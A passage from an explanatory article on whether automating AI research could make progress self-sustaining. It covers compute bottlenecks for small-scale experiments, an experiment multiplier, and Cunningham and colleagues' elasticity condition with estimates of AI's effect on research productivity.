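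Now suppose that five of the ten good ideas help only in large models, so they pass the small run no more often than bad ideas do. The lab then finds about four good ideas, using the computation of around 13 full runs for each. That still looks low, but the lab has rejected nearly all the ideas that depend on scale, which may be the most valuable. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, grows with computation. But an idea that has no effect below a certain size would still fail every small test.

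Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model as a multiplier on the number of experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a full run from a run a thousandth the size, they can do 1,000 useful experiments with the compute of one full run. A fixed multiplier doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting from small runs, the multiplier would keep rising, and thinking would be replacing compute.

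### Whether AI research can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues study when improvements in AI would speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and those models contribute to the research.

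To keep progress steady on its own, the loop has to add at least as much research effort as that progress requires. Suppose a lab has to increase its research effort by 10% a year to keep making its algorithms 12% more efficient each year. If a 12% gain in efficiency produces models that add only 9% to the research effort, progress slows unless the lab hires people or buys chips. If the models add 11%, progress speeds up on its own.

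More formally, the condition is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This return is low if ideas quickly get harder to find, so fully automating research wouldn't guarantee that progress accelerates.

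In a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become about four times as productive at 15% per point, but 2.4 times as productive at 9%.

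On these figures the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. If the return to research were twice as high as assumed, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by more than a factor of two, from threefold to tenfold a year. The 9% is also uncertain, partly because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

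The need for experiments could weaken the loop even if models keep improving. If labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, each improvement in AI adds less to research than the one before, as in the elasticity table's rows for values below 1. Tasks that only people can do may have the same effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models those tasks, with efficient algorithms letting a lab run more AI researchers and capable ones reducing the share of tasks that still need a person. It leaves out experiments, so its conditions for an explosion apply only if compute for experiments and training isn't the bottleneck.

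Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more compute to test.

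Labs can relieve a shortage of computation by buying more chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for larger experiments and more training, and those produce better models. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if every important idea needed a large run to test it. But it would need ever more computation, and the acceleration would end when electricity or investment could no longer grow fast enough.
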